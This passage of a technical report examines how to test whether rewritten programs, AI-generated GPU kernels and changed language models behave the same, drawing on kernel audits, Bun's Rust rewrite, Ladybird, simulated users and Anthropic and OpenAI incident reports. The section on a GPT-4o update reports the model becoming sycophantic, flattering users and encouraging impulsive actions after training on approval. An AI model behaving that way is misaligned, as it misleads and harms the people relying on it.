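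The specification may also be wrong or too weak. LLVM's manual was vague about how the instruction for "if x then y, otherwise z" treats invalid values. The manual had at least five possible readings, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones, which caused miscompilations. For RESOLVE, a specification might require only that a kernel never writes outside its own memory. Two kernels that compute different functions could both meet it, so Vedadi Gargary and colleagues read the specifications by hand. The solver can be wrong too. While building Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in the solver Z3 that could make it give wrong answers.

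The two softmax formulas are equal over the real numbers, but they can give different results in floating-point arithmetic. If every x is 100, exp(100) is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the simple version divides infinity by infinity and returns an error value. The optimized kernel subtracts M first and works. But a candidate that removed the subtraction from a sound reference would pass the same proof and then fail on large inputs.

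Finally, a proof covers only the programs and tensor sizes that somebody chose. A kernel in the flash-linear-attention library processes numbers in blocks of 4,096 and always writes a full block of results. This is harmless if the tensor's length is a multiple of 4,096, but if the tensor has 64 elements, the kernel writes 4,032 values past its end. A proof at length 4,096 would miss this fault, so the sizes checked should include those used in production.

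### Why language models have no such proof

No comparable proof exists for the behaviour of a large language model as a whole. One obstacle is that "the replies are no worse in quality" is a matter of judgement, and nobody has a formula for it. A claim of identical replies is precise, but quantization changes the model's numbers and therefore the function it computes, so a sound checker has to reject the claim.

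A more realistic goal would be to prove that the probabilities of the next token stay close for every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. That number alone doesn't rule out a proof. A solver can cover 2⁶⁴ pairs of integers at once because the two formulas simplify to the same thing, but the formulas for an original and a quantized model don't, so a checker would have to bound the combined effect of billions of small changes across many layers. Driscoll and colleagues point out that even for a single reordered tensor computation, contrived inputs make the worst-case error too large to be informative. Text generation makes this harder because each token the model produces becomes part of its input, so one changed token can alter everything after it.

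Proofs can still cover parts of the system. If a provider replaces one kernel and keeps the same weights, a checker can show that the old and new kernels compute the same function in exact real-number arithmetic. This rules out an algebra mistake, but rounding could still change the replies, as it did when Kaplan ran the same model on two machines.

### When to prove and when to test

A proof is appropriate when the claim is that two programs compute the same function and a checker supports the code. If developers can list everything they will ship, such as each kernel at each tensor size, checking all of it is better than checking a sample. If they can't, as with a compiler that will meet new programs, the test programs should come from both generators and real projects, with the checker as the oracle. Every undecided case counts as unproved.

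Tests are appropriate when the claim concerns quality or an average, or when the checker can't decide. Numerical code usually needs both a proof and tests. For example, an engineer replacing a softmax kernel would first prove the new one equal to the old one at each size used in production. The engineer would then run it on numbers recorded from the live model, at the precision the service uses, and include some very large values to check for overflow.

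## Testing GPU kernels and rewritten programs

Language models now write GPU kernels and translate whole programs from one programming language to another. In both cases the old version still works, so a tester can run it beside the new one on any input. Choosing the inputs and comparing the outputs is harder. A new kernel may be tested on only five random inputs, while a rewritten program can be run against tens of thousands of hand-written tests from the original, but both kinds of testing have missed faults.

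### Five random inputs

A model that writes kernels usually has to replace an operation in the machine-learning library PyTorch with something faster. KernelBench's original test runs both versions on five random inputs, all of the same shape (the dimensions of the input array). It accepts the kernel if every number in the output satisfies

|candidate − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|

According to Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, almost all benchmarks of this kind use a similar test.

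Suppose a kernel should average 1,000 numbers, but a mistake in its loop makes it skip the last one, so it adds up the other 999 and divides by 1,000. If the test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, the missing number changes the average by at most 0.001. The tolerance is never below 0.01, so the kernel passes on all five inputs and would pass on any others drawn the same way. Now suppose a real input has ordinary values averaging 0.5, followed by a final value of 10,000. The correct average is about 10.5, but the kernel returns 0.5. A shorter test input would also expose the mistake. With 10 random numbers, skipping one typically lowers the average by 0.05, and the tolerance is only about 0.015.

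Some mistakes would pass at any tolerance. The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with 0, and a kernel might implement it as "if x > 0, return x, otherwise return 0". This matches PyTorch's ReLU exactly on ordinary numbers. But computers also have a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for the result of an invalid calculation such as 0/0. Every comparison with NaN is false, so this kernel turns NaN into 0, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN.

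Five tests are also very few. A kernel that fails on 45% of random inputs of the tested shape still has about a 5% chance of passing all five, since (1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05. Passing all five therefore shows with 95% confidence only that the kernel fails less than about 45% of the time, even on random inputs of that shape.

### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha built a stricter test and ran it on kernels from Dr. Kernel, a public set of 8,920 training examples in which a model replaces a PyTorch operation. They selected kernels that had a recorded speedup and implemented common operations, such as matrix multiplication and softmax. The data don't record correctness separately, so the speedup was the best available sign that the project had accepted a kernel. They then removed kernels that their test couldn't check or that failed because of incompatible software, which left 2,638.

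They applied ten checks to these kernels. The table gives the failure rates for four of the checks, each as a share of the kernels to which that check applies.

| Check | Failed |
|---|---|
| NaN and infinities in the input produce NaN and infinities in the same places as in PyTorch's output | 34.2% |
| The kernel works on shapes other than the original one | 18.1% |
| Given half-precision inputs, the kernel still adds them up in 32-bit precision | 13.8% |
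| Five runs on the same input give identical results, and no result overwrites another | 4.9% |

Overall, 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one check. When Shah and Shrestha applied KernelBench's test to the same kernels, it accepted 1,487 that their own test rejected and rejected only 14 that theirs accepted. KernelBench's stricter version, with a tolerance of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, still accepted 1,263 of the kernels that failed their test.

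Some of these failures depend on how much rounding error a tester accepts. Shah and Shrestha therefore separately counted the kernels that failed regardless of the tolerance, for example by giving different results on repeated runs or by not running at all. They found 1,043 (39.5%), of which 868 mishandled NaN or infinities. Without the check for NaN and infinities, the count falls to 229 (8.7%).

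One of the faulty kernels multiplied matrices four times as fast as PyTorch by storing every result in the same piece of memory. It would pass a test that makes one call and checks the answer, but if a program made two calls and then used both answers, the second would already have overwritten the first. Another kernel returned NaN when every input was about a million.

A very strict test can also reject good kernels, so Shah and Shrestha ran theirs on seven kernels of their own. All seven passed, but they had used six of them to set the tolerances, which weakens this evidence. They also examined 31 disputed kernels by hand. Sixteen were clearly broken, 8 had real errors whose importance depended on the tolerance, and 7 were outside the scope of the test. They chose the 31 to cover every type of failure, so these proportions don't apply to the whole set, but some of the 1,487 rejections are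 probably unfair too.

### What the audit implies for ordinary use

These adversarial checks feed the kernels zeros, extremely large and small numbers, and NaN at chosen positions, inputs that a kernel's author may never have meant to support. The 62.1% and 39.5% are therefore shares of kernels with a fault that such inputs can expose, not failure rates in use. A kernel that mishandles only NaN fails only when its input contains NaN, which may never happen in a model that works properly.

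Infinities are more common. Many implementations of attention, the operation that lets a language model draw on earlier tokens, assign a score of −∞ to tokens the model must ignore. NaN is also useful during training because it shows developers that a calculation has gone wrong. When Shah and Shrestha trained models with a kernel they had written by hand, they traced a NaN to a number that had grown too large. A kernel that replaced NaN with 0 would have hidden the problem, and training would have continued on bad numbers.

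The results also vary with the source of the kernels. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 kernels from the Sakana AI CUDA Engineer archive. All failed at least one check, mostly because they supported only 32-bit numbers. Apart from precision failures, 43 kernels failed, 37 of them on a new shape. Only one gave wrong values on the main set of numerical inputs.

Sarkar's *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with 15 correct kernels and 9 that contained deliberate mistakes of the kind language models make. Random tests with varied shapes, a more precise reference and a tolerance chosen for each operation caught all 9 and accepted all 15. Because the mistakes were planted, the experiment doesn't measure how common they are. Shah and Shrestha also report that, in a companion paper by Sarkar, tightening the tolerance raised the share of faulty versions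 caught from 73% to 82%, but the test also began to reject about 1% of the correct ones.

None of these experiments used inputs recorded from a working model. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often accepted kernels fail on such inputs, or how often they spoil a training run.

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate it from Zig to Rust, mainly to prevent memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated about 535,000 lines of code, while other copies reviewed each change. The project took 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is an insider's account.

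The acceptance test was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on either version. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests in 4,174 files and made about 1.4 million individual checks. It included tests for memory leaks and stress tests that started about 10,000 processes.

In the first full automated test run of Bun's Rust rewrite, 972 test files failed, about 23%. Two days later, 23 files still failed. Five days before the merge, Sumner said that 99.8% of the suite passed on one version of Linux (quoted in Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*). By 14 May, every test passed on all six supported platforms. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the new code.

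By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions (things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one) and had fixed them all. Sumner explains four:

| What went wrong | What it took to trigger |
|---|---|
| Some React pages broke when a developer edited a file | A release build, because debug builds worked |
| Bun crashed when reading a piece of text | A marker for the UTF-16 encoding, followed by an odd number of bytes |
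| Bun crashed on large projects | More than 270,272 long file names, where the old limit was 8.4 million |
| Bun printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr" | A clickable link directly before a colour code |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In the first case, the Zig code checked the result of an operation with the function `assert`, which Claude translated as Rust's `debug_assert!`. Rust removes `debug_assert!` from release builds, including the operation inside it. Tests run only on the debug build could not have exposed this fault, no matter how many inputs they used.

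The file-name limit came from a temporary value that Claude had left in the code, with a comment that a later stage should replace it. A reviewer could have found the limit by searching for such comments, but finding it by testing would have required a project with hundreds of thousands of file names.

At least one test failed because the new Rust version of Bun used less memory per nested level than the old version. The test expected an error for a configuration file with 25,000 nested levels, but the Rust version read the file successfully.

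### Criticism of the test suite

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, questioned whether the test suite was good enough to check a million new lines of code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he pointed out that the Zig version had passed the same tests and still had the many bugs that Sumner gave as the reason for leaving Zig. Kelley also disputed Sumner's statement that the team had been testing the Zig version continuously with generated programs, saying the team had told Zig's developers that it did no such testing.

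AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the rewrite by citing the process around the tests, including a written porting guide, a trial on three files and reviewers whose only task was to find faults. The reviewers caught bugs before the merge, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Rust's compiler also rejects many of the memory errors that had occurred in the Zig version, although about 4% of the new code is in blocks where programmers have turned off some of these checks.

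These safeguards answer part of Kelley's objection. The compiler can rule out a class of memory errors that the tests had missed, but it can't check whether the new code does the same thing as the old. The project relied on tests and reviewers for that, and both missed 19 known faults. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* lists an extremely robust test suite among the conditions for such a rewrite, so that developers know the program works when the tests pass. The experiences of Bun and Claude's C Compiler don't support that much confidence. Claude's C Compiler passed almost all of GCC's torture tests and then failed on generated programs. Because people chose the tests by hand, passing even 1.4 million checks doesn't bound the failure rate in use.

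The rewrite may still have been a good decision. By July, Sumner had counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version had fixed. Prisma, a database company, ran a script that reproduced a known memory leak on both versions. The old version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds and, in a longer test, grew until the system stopped it. The Rust version peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. This result supports the claim that the new version is better in one respect, but not that the two versions are equivalent.

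### After the release

Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and Sumner wrote that hardly anyone noticed. That was a large trial on natural inputs, but it covered only one program's particular use of Bun. The general release followed on 20 August as Bun 1.4. Two weeks later, Bun's release notes for version 1.4.1 (2026) labelled 15 of the newly fixed bugs as regressions in 1.4.0.

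Several of the 15 affected other people's packages or appeared only on certain machines. One affected the package `@prisma/client` because it stopped Bun from deleting a folder and its contents. Another broke `testcontainers`, a package for running tests, because Bun exited before a network connection had opened. On Macs, Bun could no longer find some hosts reachable only through a VPN. On Windows, packaging a program failed in certain folders shared with Linux. The first two were faults in Bun's own functions, so a short test on any machine could have caught them. Catching the last two required a machine with a particular network or folder setup.

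Bun's release notes for version 1.4 (2026) don't identify which of the 15 came from the translation. They also list many new features and more than 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3, and any of those changes could have broken something, so it is hard to judge the rewrite by how it performed in use. Releasing the translation first, with no other changes, would have made its effects easier to isolate.

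Generated inputs also exposed faults. After the merge, the team began running generated files through all of Bun's parsers, which read formats such as JavaScript, CSS and JSON5. By July the parsers had processed 100 billion of these inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Sumner doesn't say how many of the underlying bugs were already in the Zig version. A tester could find out by running each failing input on both versions.

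### Ladybird's two compilers

The developers of the web browser Ladybird used a stricter test on a smaller job, translating the first part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. This part reads a script, builds a tree of its structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine carries out. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes two weeks of work with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that produced about 25,000 lines of Rust.

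Andreas Kling, the project's founder, required both versions to produce identical bytecode. They did on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests.

Comparing bytecode reveals more than checking whether each test passes. For example, a script might print "small" if a number is below 10 and "large" otherwise. Testing it with the number 5 won't reveal a mistake in how the compiler translates the "large" branch. The bytecode contains both branches, so a comparison will reveal the mistake even though the test never runs that branch.

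The requirement also means that any script can serve as a differential test. Ladybird (2026) describes a setting that runs both compilers on every script and compares their output. Kling reports that he browsed the web extensively with this setting on and that the output was always identical. He doesn't name the sites or say how many pages he visited, so nobody can repeat the check or use it to calculate a bound on how often the outputs differ. One person's browsing also isn't a random sample, and many sites load the same popular libraries, so a thousand pages may contain far fewer than a thousand different scripts.

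To match the C++ version's output exactly, the Rust code has to imitate details such as how the old compiler assigns temporary storage, even where a simpler design would work equally well. It also has to reproduce any bugs in the old compiler. Kling accepted these constraints for the first version and plans to simplify the code once the project is ready to retire the old compiler. After that, harmless changes to the bytecode will show up as differences, so testers will need another way to compare the results.

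Much of Bun would be harder to test in this way. A compiler only turns one text into another, but Bun also deletes files, contacts servers and starts other programs, so running everything twice could do damage. Its parsers and its bundler, which combines many JavaScript files into one, are more like Ladybird's compiler, and the team could have run the old and new versions of them on thousands of public packages and compared the results. Sumner doesn't mention such a comparison in his account.

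### Building a stronger acceptance test

A better test uses more varied shapes and values. For a kernel that works in blocks of 64, the tester would include lengths of 1, 63, 64 and 65, along with every length used in production. The values should include zeros, very large and very small numbers, and an input with one extreme value in the last position, which would catch the averaging kernel described earlier. They should also include NaN and infinities, unless the claim explicitly excludes them. The tester should keep the first result while making a second call, to catch kernels that overwrite their own output. Storing the random seed lets the tester repeat any failure exactly.

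The tolerance should reflect the rounding error that a correct kernel can produce. For a sum of N numbers, Shah and Shrestha allow an error of roughly

4 × ε × √N × scale

where ε is the relative precision of the number format and the scale is the typical size of the values. For 1,000 values of about 1 in 32-bit precision, this comes to 0.000015. The averaging kernel's error would exceed that on about 98% of random inputs, although every one of them passes at 0.01.

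An engineer replacing a kernel can also test the replacement on recorded inputs, by saving the arrays that reach the old kernel during the model's normal use. Saving calls at random over several days is better than saving the first thousand, which may all come from a few similar requests. If full arrays take too much space, the engineer can record the shape, number format, largest value and count of NaNs for every call, and keep only some arrays in full. Even these summaries are enough to check whether the synthetic tests cover the range that occurs in use.

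The old and new versions can then run side by side on live inputs, with users receiving only the old version's output. The tester should first run the old version twice on the same inputs, since some outputs vary between runs even when the code hasn't changed. A program that changes files or contacts servers needs a disposable copy of its environment, or recorded replies from the servers. Keeping the old version available after the switch also helps, as Ladybird did with a setting that brings back the C++ compiler.

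Failures will still reach users, and each one should become a permanent test. Version 1.4.1 of Bun sometimes gave two variables the same name, so programs that included the web framework Elysia wouldn't load. Bun's release notes for version 1.4.2 (2026), published a day later, include a function of a few lines that shows the problem. According to the notes, the team also added a regression test.

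A test that repeats only the reported case can miss other forms of the same fault. The naming bug could also give a variable the same name as a function's parameter, and the program would then load normally but compute wrong values. For the crash on UTF-16 text, a tester could try every length from 0 to 10 bytes, with and without the encoding marker. These 22 short tests would cover the reported combination and similar ones.

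## Testing a changed language model: test prompts and user prompts

A company that changes a language model, or the software around it, can run the old and new versions on the same prompts, as Ladybird ran two compilers on the same scripts. Most test prompts come from benchmarks or from other models. Users' prompts tend to be shorter and vaguer, and often arrive in the middle of a long session or in a language the testers don't speak. Several research groups have measured these differences since 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have described changes that passed their tests and then failed in use.

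### What users leave out

Developers who ask a coding agent for help usually say what is wrong and little else. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compared 718 such requests with 1,229 tasks from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests on GitHub. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated only the problem, at most adding a detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks gave so little. The others also explained, for example, what the program should do instead or how to reproduce the bug. Real requests differed less in length, averaging 1,427 characters against 1,672 to 2,776 for the usual benchmarks.

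Kim and colleagues then cut the descriptions of 381 benchmark tasks down to what users typically provide and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them in a casual tone. This lowered the success rate of seven models by 6.4 percentage points on average. The missing information mattered more than the tone. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate by 8 points, while steps for reproducing the bug and details of the environment made no measurable difference. Changing only the style had small effects that varied by model. Testers who want more realistic prompts should therefore remove information before they change the tone.

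An equivalence claim can still hold after such a drop if both systems lose the same amount, but the seven models lost from 4.0 to 8.0 points. On the original tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.6 points higher than MiMo V2.5 Pro. On the shortened tasks it scored 2.4 points lower, so the difference moved from inside a 2-point margin to outside it. Repeated runs varied by about a point, so part of this change may be due to chance.

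Synthetic prompts can also exaggerate a difference. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the search function of Denmark's national encyclopedia, where people type short phrases such as the Danish for "human anatomy". An ordinary search found at least one source for 72.2% of 1,000 queries from the site's logs. A slower method, in which a language model first drafts a hypothetical answer and the system looks for articles that match it, found sources for 86.4%, a gain of 14.2 points. On 1,000 keyword queries written by a model, the gain was 32.9 points. An engineer who tested only on the model-written queries would have expected dropping the slower method to reduce coverage by more than twice as much as it would on real queries.

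Hussain and Nielbo report a wider gap in their headline figures, with over 90% of synthetic queries needing a language model's help but only 27.8% of real ones. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the ordinary search found nothing. By that measure, the figure for the synthetic keywords would be a little under 40%, so the 90% seems to be based on a different measure.

Smaller comparisons of search questions found differences in the same direction. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), 51 real queries tended to have fewer words than 31 synthetic ones. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) describes model-written questions as more specific and technical than users' questions, which were often general or even vague. The exception was SQuAD, a reading test whose human-written questions are also very specific. People wrote those questions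 for a dataset, so they are synthetic inputs too.

Models imitate single messages fairly well. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 received conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT, and guessed the user's next message. A judge model rated the real message as more typical of a user in 63.2% of 998 pairs and the imitation in 11.8%, and the rest were ties. The largest gap between real and imitated messages was in how people spread information over several messages, which a test of single prompts can't reproduce.

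Natural inputs aren't always more varied than synthetic ones, either. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that a random sample of WildChat users wasn't necessarily more diverse than recent synthetic datasets. Models still had more trouble interpreting the real conversations. Their most common mistake was to infer a lasting trait from too little evidence, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. A synthetic test set can therefore be as varied as real use and still be too easy.

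### Simulated users

Testers of customer-service agents usually have a language model play the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of this kind, the simulated customer follows a written instruction, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A program then checks whether the agent left the airline's or shop's database in the right state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 benchmark tasks and compared them with 31 models playing the same role. The models were more cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting, as people would. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

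Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that inflates the agent's success rate. But for the best simulators, the effect on success was small. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across five levels of difficulty. The rates for different groups of people differed by 8.1 points. Models were less reliable at rating the service. GPT-5.1 scored the agent's overall quality higher than people did, by 18% of the rating scale.

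In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent and changed only the model that simulated the customer. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulator raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A tester who upgrades the simulator after testing the reference but before testing the candidate could therefore see a gain of about 9 percentage points from an agent that hasn't changed.

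In their comparison with people, the simulated customer underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. They ran each task five times with the simulated customer and chose 18 tasks, three at each level from no successes to five, so the simulated average was 50%. Participants in the United States succeeded 45.2% of the time. They succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer never did, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it succeeded in three of five runs. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the gap on tasks with no simulated successes, because a task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs and would probably succeed at least once in five more.

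The simulator also represented some people better than others. The average gap between simulated and human success was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The first group succeeded 50.6% of the time and the second 39.4%.

The people in both studies were acting out instructions, so their conversations were not natural use either. Both studies also compared human customers with simulated ones, rather than comparing agents. An overly polite simulator may inflate the scores of the reference and the candidate equally, which would leave the difference between them about right, but neither study tested this.

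### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes were responsible.

The first fault appeared only in sessions that had been resumed after more than an hour idle. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation for use in later turns. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume these sessions. By then the stored copy of the conversation had expired and the server would have to process everything again, so the tool was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The model's responses became forgetful and repetitive, and it made odd choices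 of tools. The deletions also kept invalidating the stored copy, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. To notice the fault, a tester needed a session with extended thinking switched on, a break of more than an hour, and then several more turns. If 1 real session in 20 resumes after such a break, a random sample of 59 sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one. But replaying the messages without the breaks would not trigger the fault, so the test also has to move the clock forward. It should check directly that each request still contains the reasoning it should, because the model may finish the task even when that reasoning is missing.

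Staff didn't notice the fault partly because many of them weren't using the public build but one with features still under test. An internal experiment with message queues made the fault harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning also hid it in most command-line sessions, so even testing the public build didn't reveal it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. When Anthropic later had Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code, along with the other code they needed for context, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

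The second fault was a line added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the tool gives the model. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, its engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

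Small evaluations easily miss a drop of this size. Suppose it means 3 percentage points, and 14% of answers flip between the two versions, as is typical for compressed models on MMLU. A one-sided paired test then needs about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.14 / 0.03² ≈ 960

tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks. It also ran several evaluations and reports a drop on only one, which could be chance, although the same drop in two models makes that less likely.

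In the third change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic thought the trade-off was worthwhile, but users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April. More test prompts wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because the tests had already shown the loss in quality. Anthropic had misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed, which is a question about the equivalence margin.

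Each change affected different users over a different period, so together they looked like one vague decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

### Faults that depend on the server

The same prompt can also work on one server and fail on another. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's servers that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025, while the models themselves stayed the same.

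From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were wrongly sent to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load sent more traffic to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's next messages usually followed it, so some people had repeated bad replies while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

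The second fault, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English replies, and some code contained syntax errors.

The third was a miscompilation. To choose the next token, the server first finds the most probable candidates in the model's vocabulary. Sorting the whole vocabulary exactly was slow, so Anthropic used an approximate method that might get some of the least likely candidates wrong. But the model calculated probabilities in 16-bit precision, and the compiler silently moved some of the operations to 32 bits. Different steps could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the candidates.

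Anthropic had added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed a deeper bug in the approximate method. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together), the method returned completely wrong candidates. Whether it failed also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. A user's prompt could therefore succeed in one batch and fail in the next. Anthropic switched to the exact method, which had become fast enough, and moved more operations to 32 bits.

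Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so the final answer may still be right. Averages also dilute rare faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the average success rate can't fall by more than 0.8 points, even if every affected reply is useless. An 80% chance of detecting that loss would require about 13,500 tasks if 14% of answers flip, by the same calculation used for the system prompt. An evaluation that bypasses the production router can't reveal a routing fault, however many tasks it includes. Anthropic now runs evaluations continuously on its production systems.

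Users supplied much of the evidence. Their detailed reports helped isolate the bugs, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). But Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the natural inputs that had produced failures.

For the compiler bug, a well-chosen synthetic test might have worked better than natural inputs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a reader, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests. A unit test could give the approximate and exact methods the same lists of random numbers at many batch sizes and check that both return the largest. Because this tests the list of candidates instead of the finished reply, the error can't be masked by the model recovering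 from it. But the test would need to compile the function together with its neighbouring operations, since whether the bug appeared depended on them.

### When users approve of the fault

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that real users had tested and liked. The update made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed testing.

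OpenAI's evaluations of mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. So did the results of an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

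The A/B test used natural inputs, so the weakness was in the test oracle. One of its measures was how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI had also added this kind of feedback to the rewards used to train the update, and acknowledges that it can favour agreeable replies. If users approve of flattery, training on their approval encourages it, and the resulting model will score better on a test that measures approval.

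OpenAI thinks several changes together caused the problem, including the new reward and changes involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. Engineers had also evaluated the combined model, but they didn't test for this behaviour.

A simple synthetic test could have measured the sycophancy. The tester asks a question with a known answer, asks it again while confidently asserting a wrong answer, and compares how often the new and old models give in. OpenAI has said it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release.

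### Compressed models: the prompts or the scoring?

If users see a loss that a benchmark misses, the benchmark may have the wrong prompts or score the replies in a way that hides the loss. Research on compressed models helps separate these explanations.

In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) tested a 4-bit version of Command R+, Cohere's 103-billion-parameter model. Its scores on automatic benchmarks fell by 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese. When native speakers compared its replies with the original model's on 150 prompts, the drops were 16.6% and 16.0%.

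The benchmark percentages are relative losses in scores such as accuracy, whereas the human percentages are based on how often raters preferred the compressed model, where 50% would mean no difference. A 16% loss therefore means that raters preferred it in 42% of the comparisons. A model that was slightly worse on every prompt could lose nearly all of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, a win rate from only 150 prompts has a 95% interval of about 8 points either way, so the interval for Japanese runs from about 34% to 50%.

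The prompts that Marchisio and colleagues call realistic were not messages from users. They were written to be harder than public benchmarks, and people translated them from English. The researchers also used 150 easier prompts, and had GPT-4 and a reward model (a model that predicts which replies people will prefer) judge the same replies that the human raters judged. The table gives the 4-bit model's average loss in French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean, in the same units as the figures from the human raters.

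| Judge | Harder prompts | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4 | 12.1% | 9.5% |
| Reward model | 7.7% | 4.7% |

Harder prompts gave larger losses with every judge, by between 2.6 and 6.4 points. In English, however, the human raters saw a larger loss on the easier prompts (10.0% against 7.4%). Losses were larger when GPT-4 judged the replies than when people did. The biggest difference was between the benchmarks, where the average loss was 0.9%, and any comparison of whole replies. The two kinds of test differ in their prompts, type of answer and unit of measurement, so the study doesn't show how much each one contributes to the difference.

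Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. Their quantization method uses a sample text, usually in English, to decide which of a model's weights need the most precision. They compressed Llama 3.3 70B using English, Norwegian and Malayalam texts and tested each version on a benchmark in English and in machine-translated Norwegian. They found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests.

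Borgersen and Goodwin's result provides little evidence about Marchisio's. They compared sample texts, used no human raters, and limited the model to one token on the multiple-choice questions. They also set no equivalence margin, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish the claim in their title. They accept that native speakers might still notice differences in how natural the language sounds.

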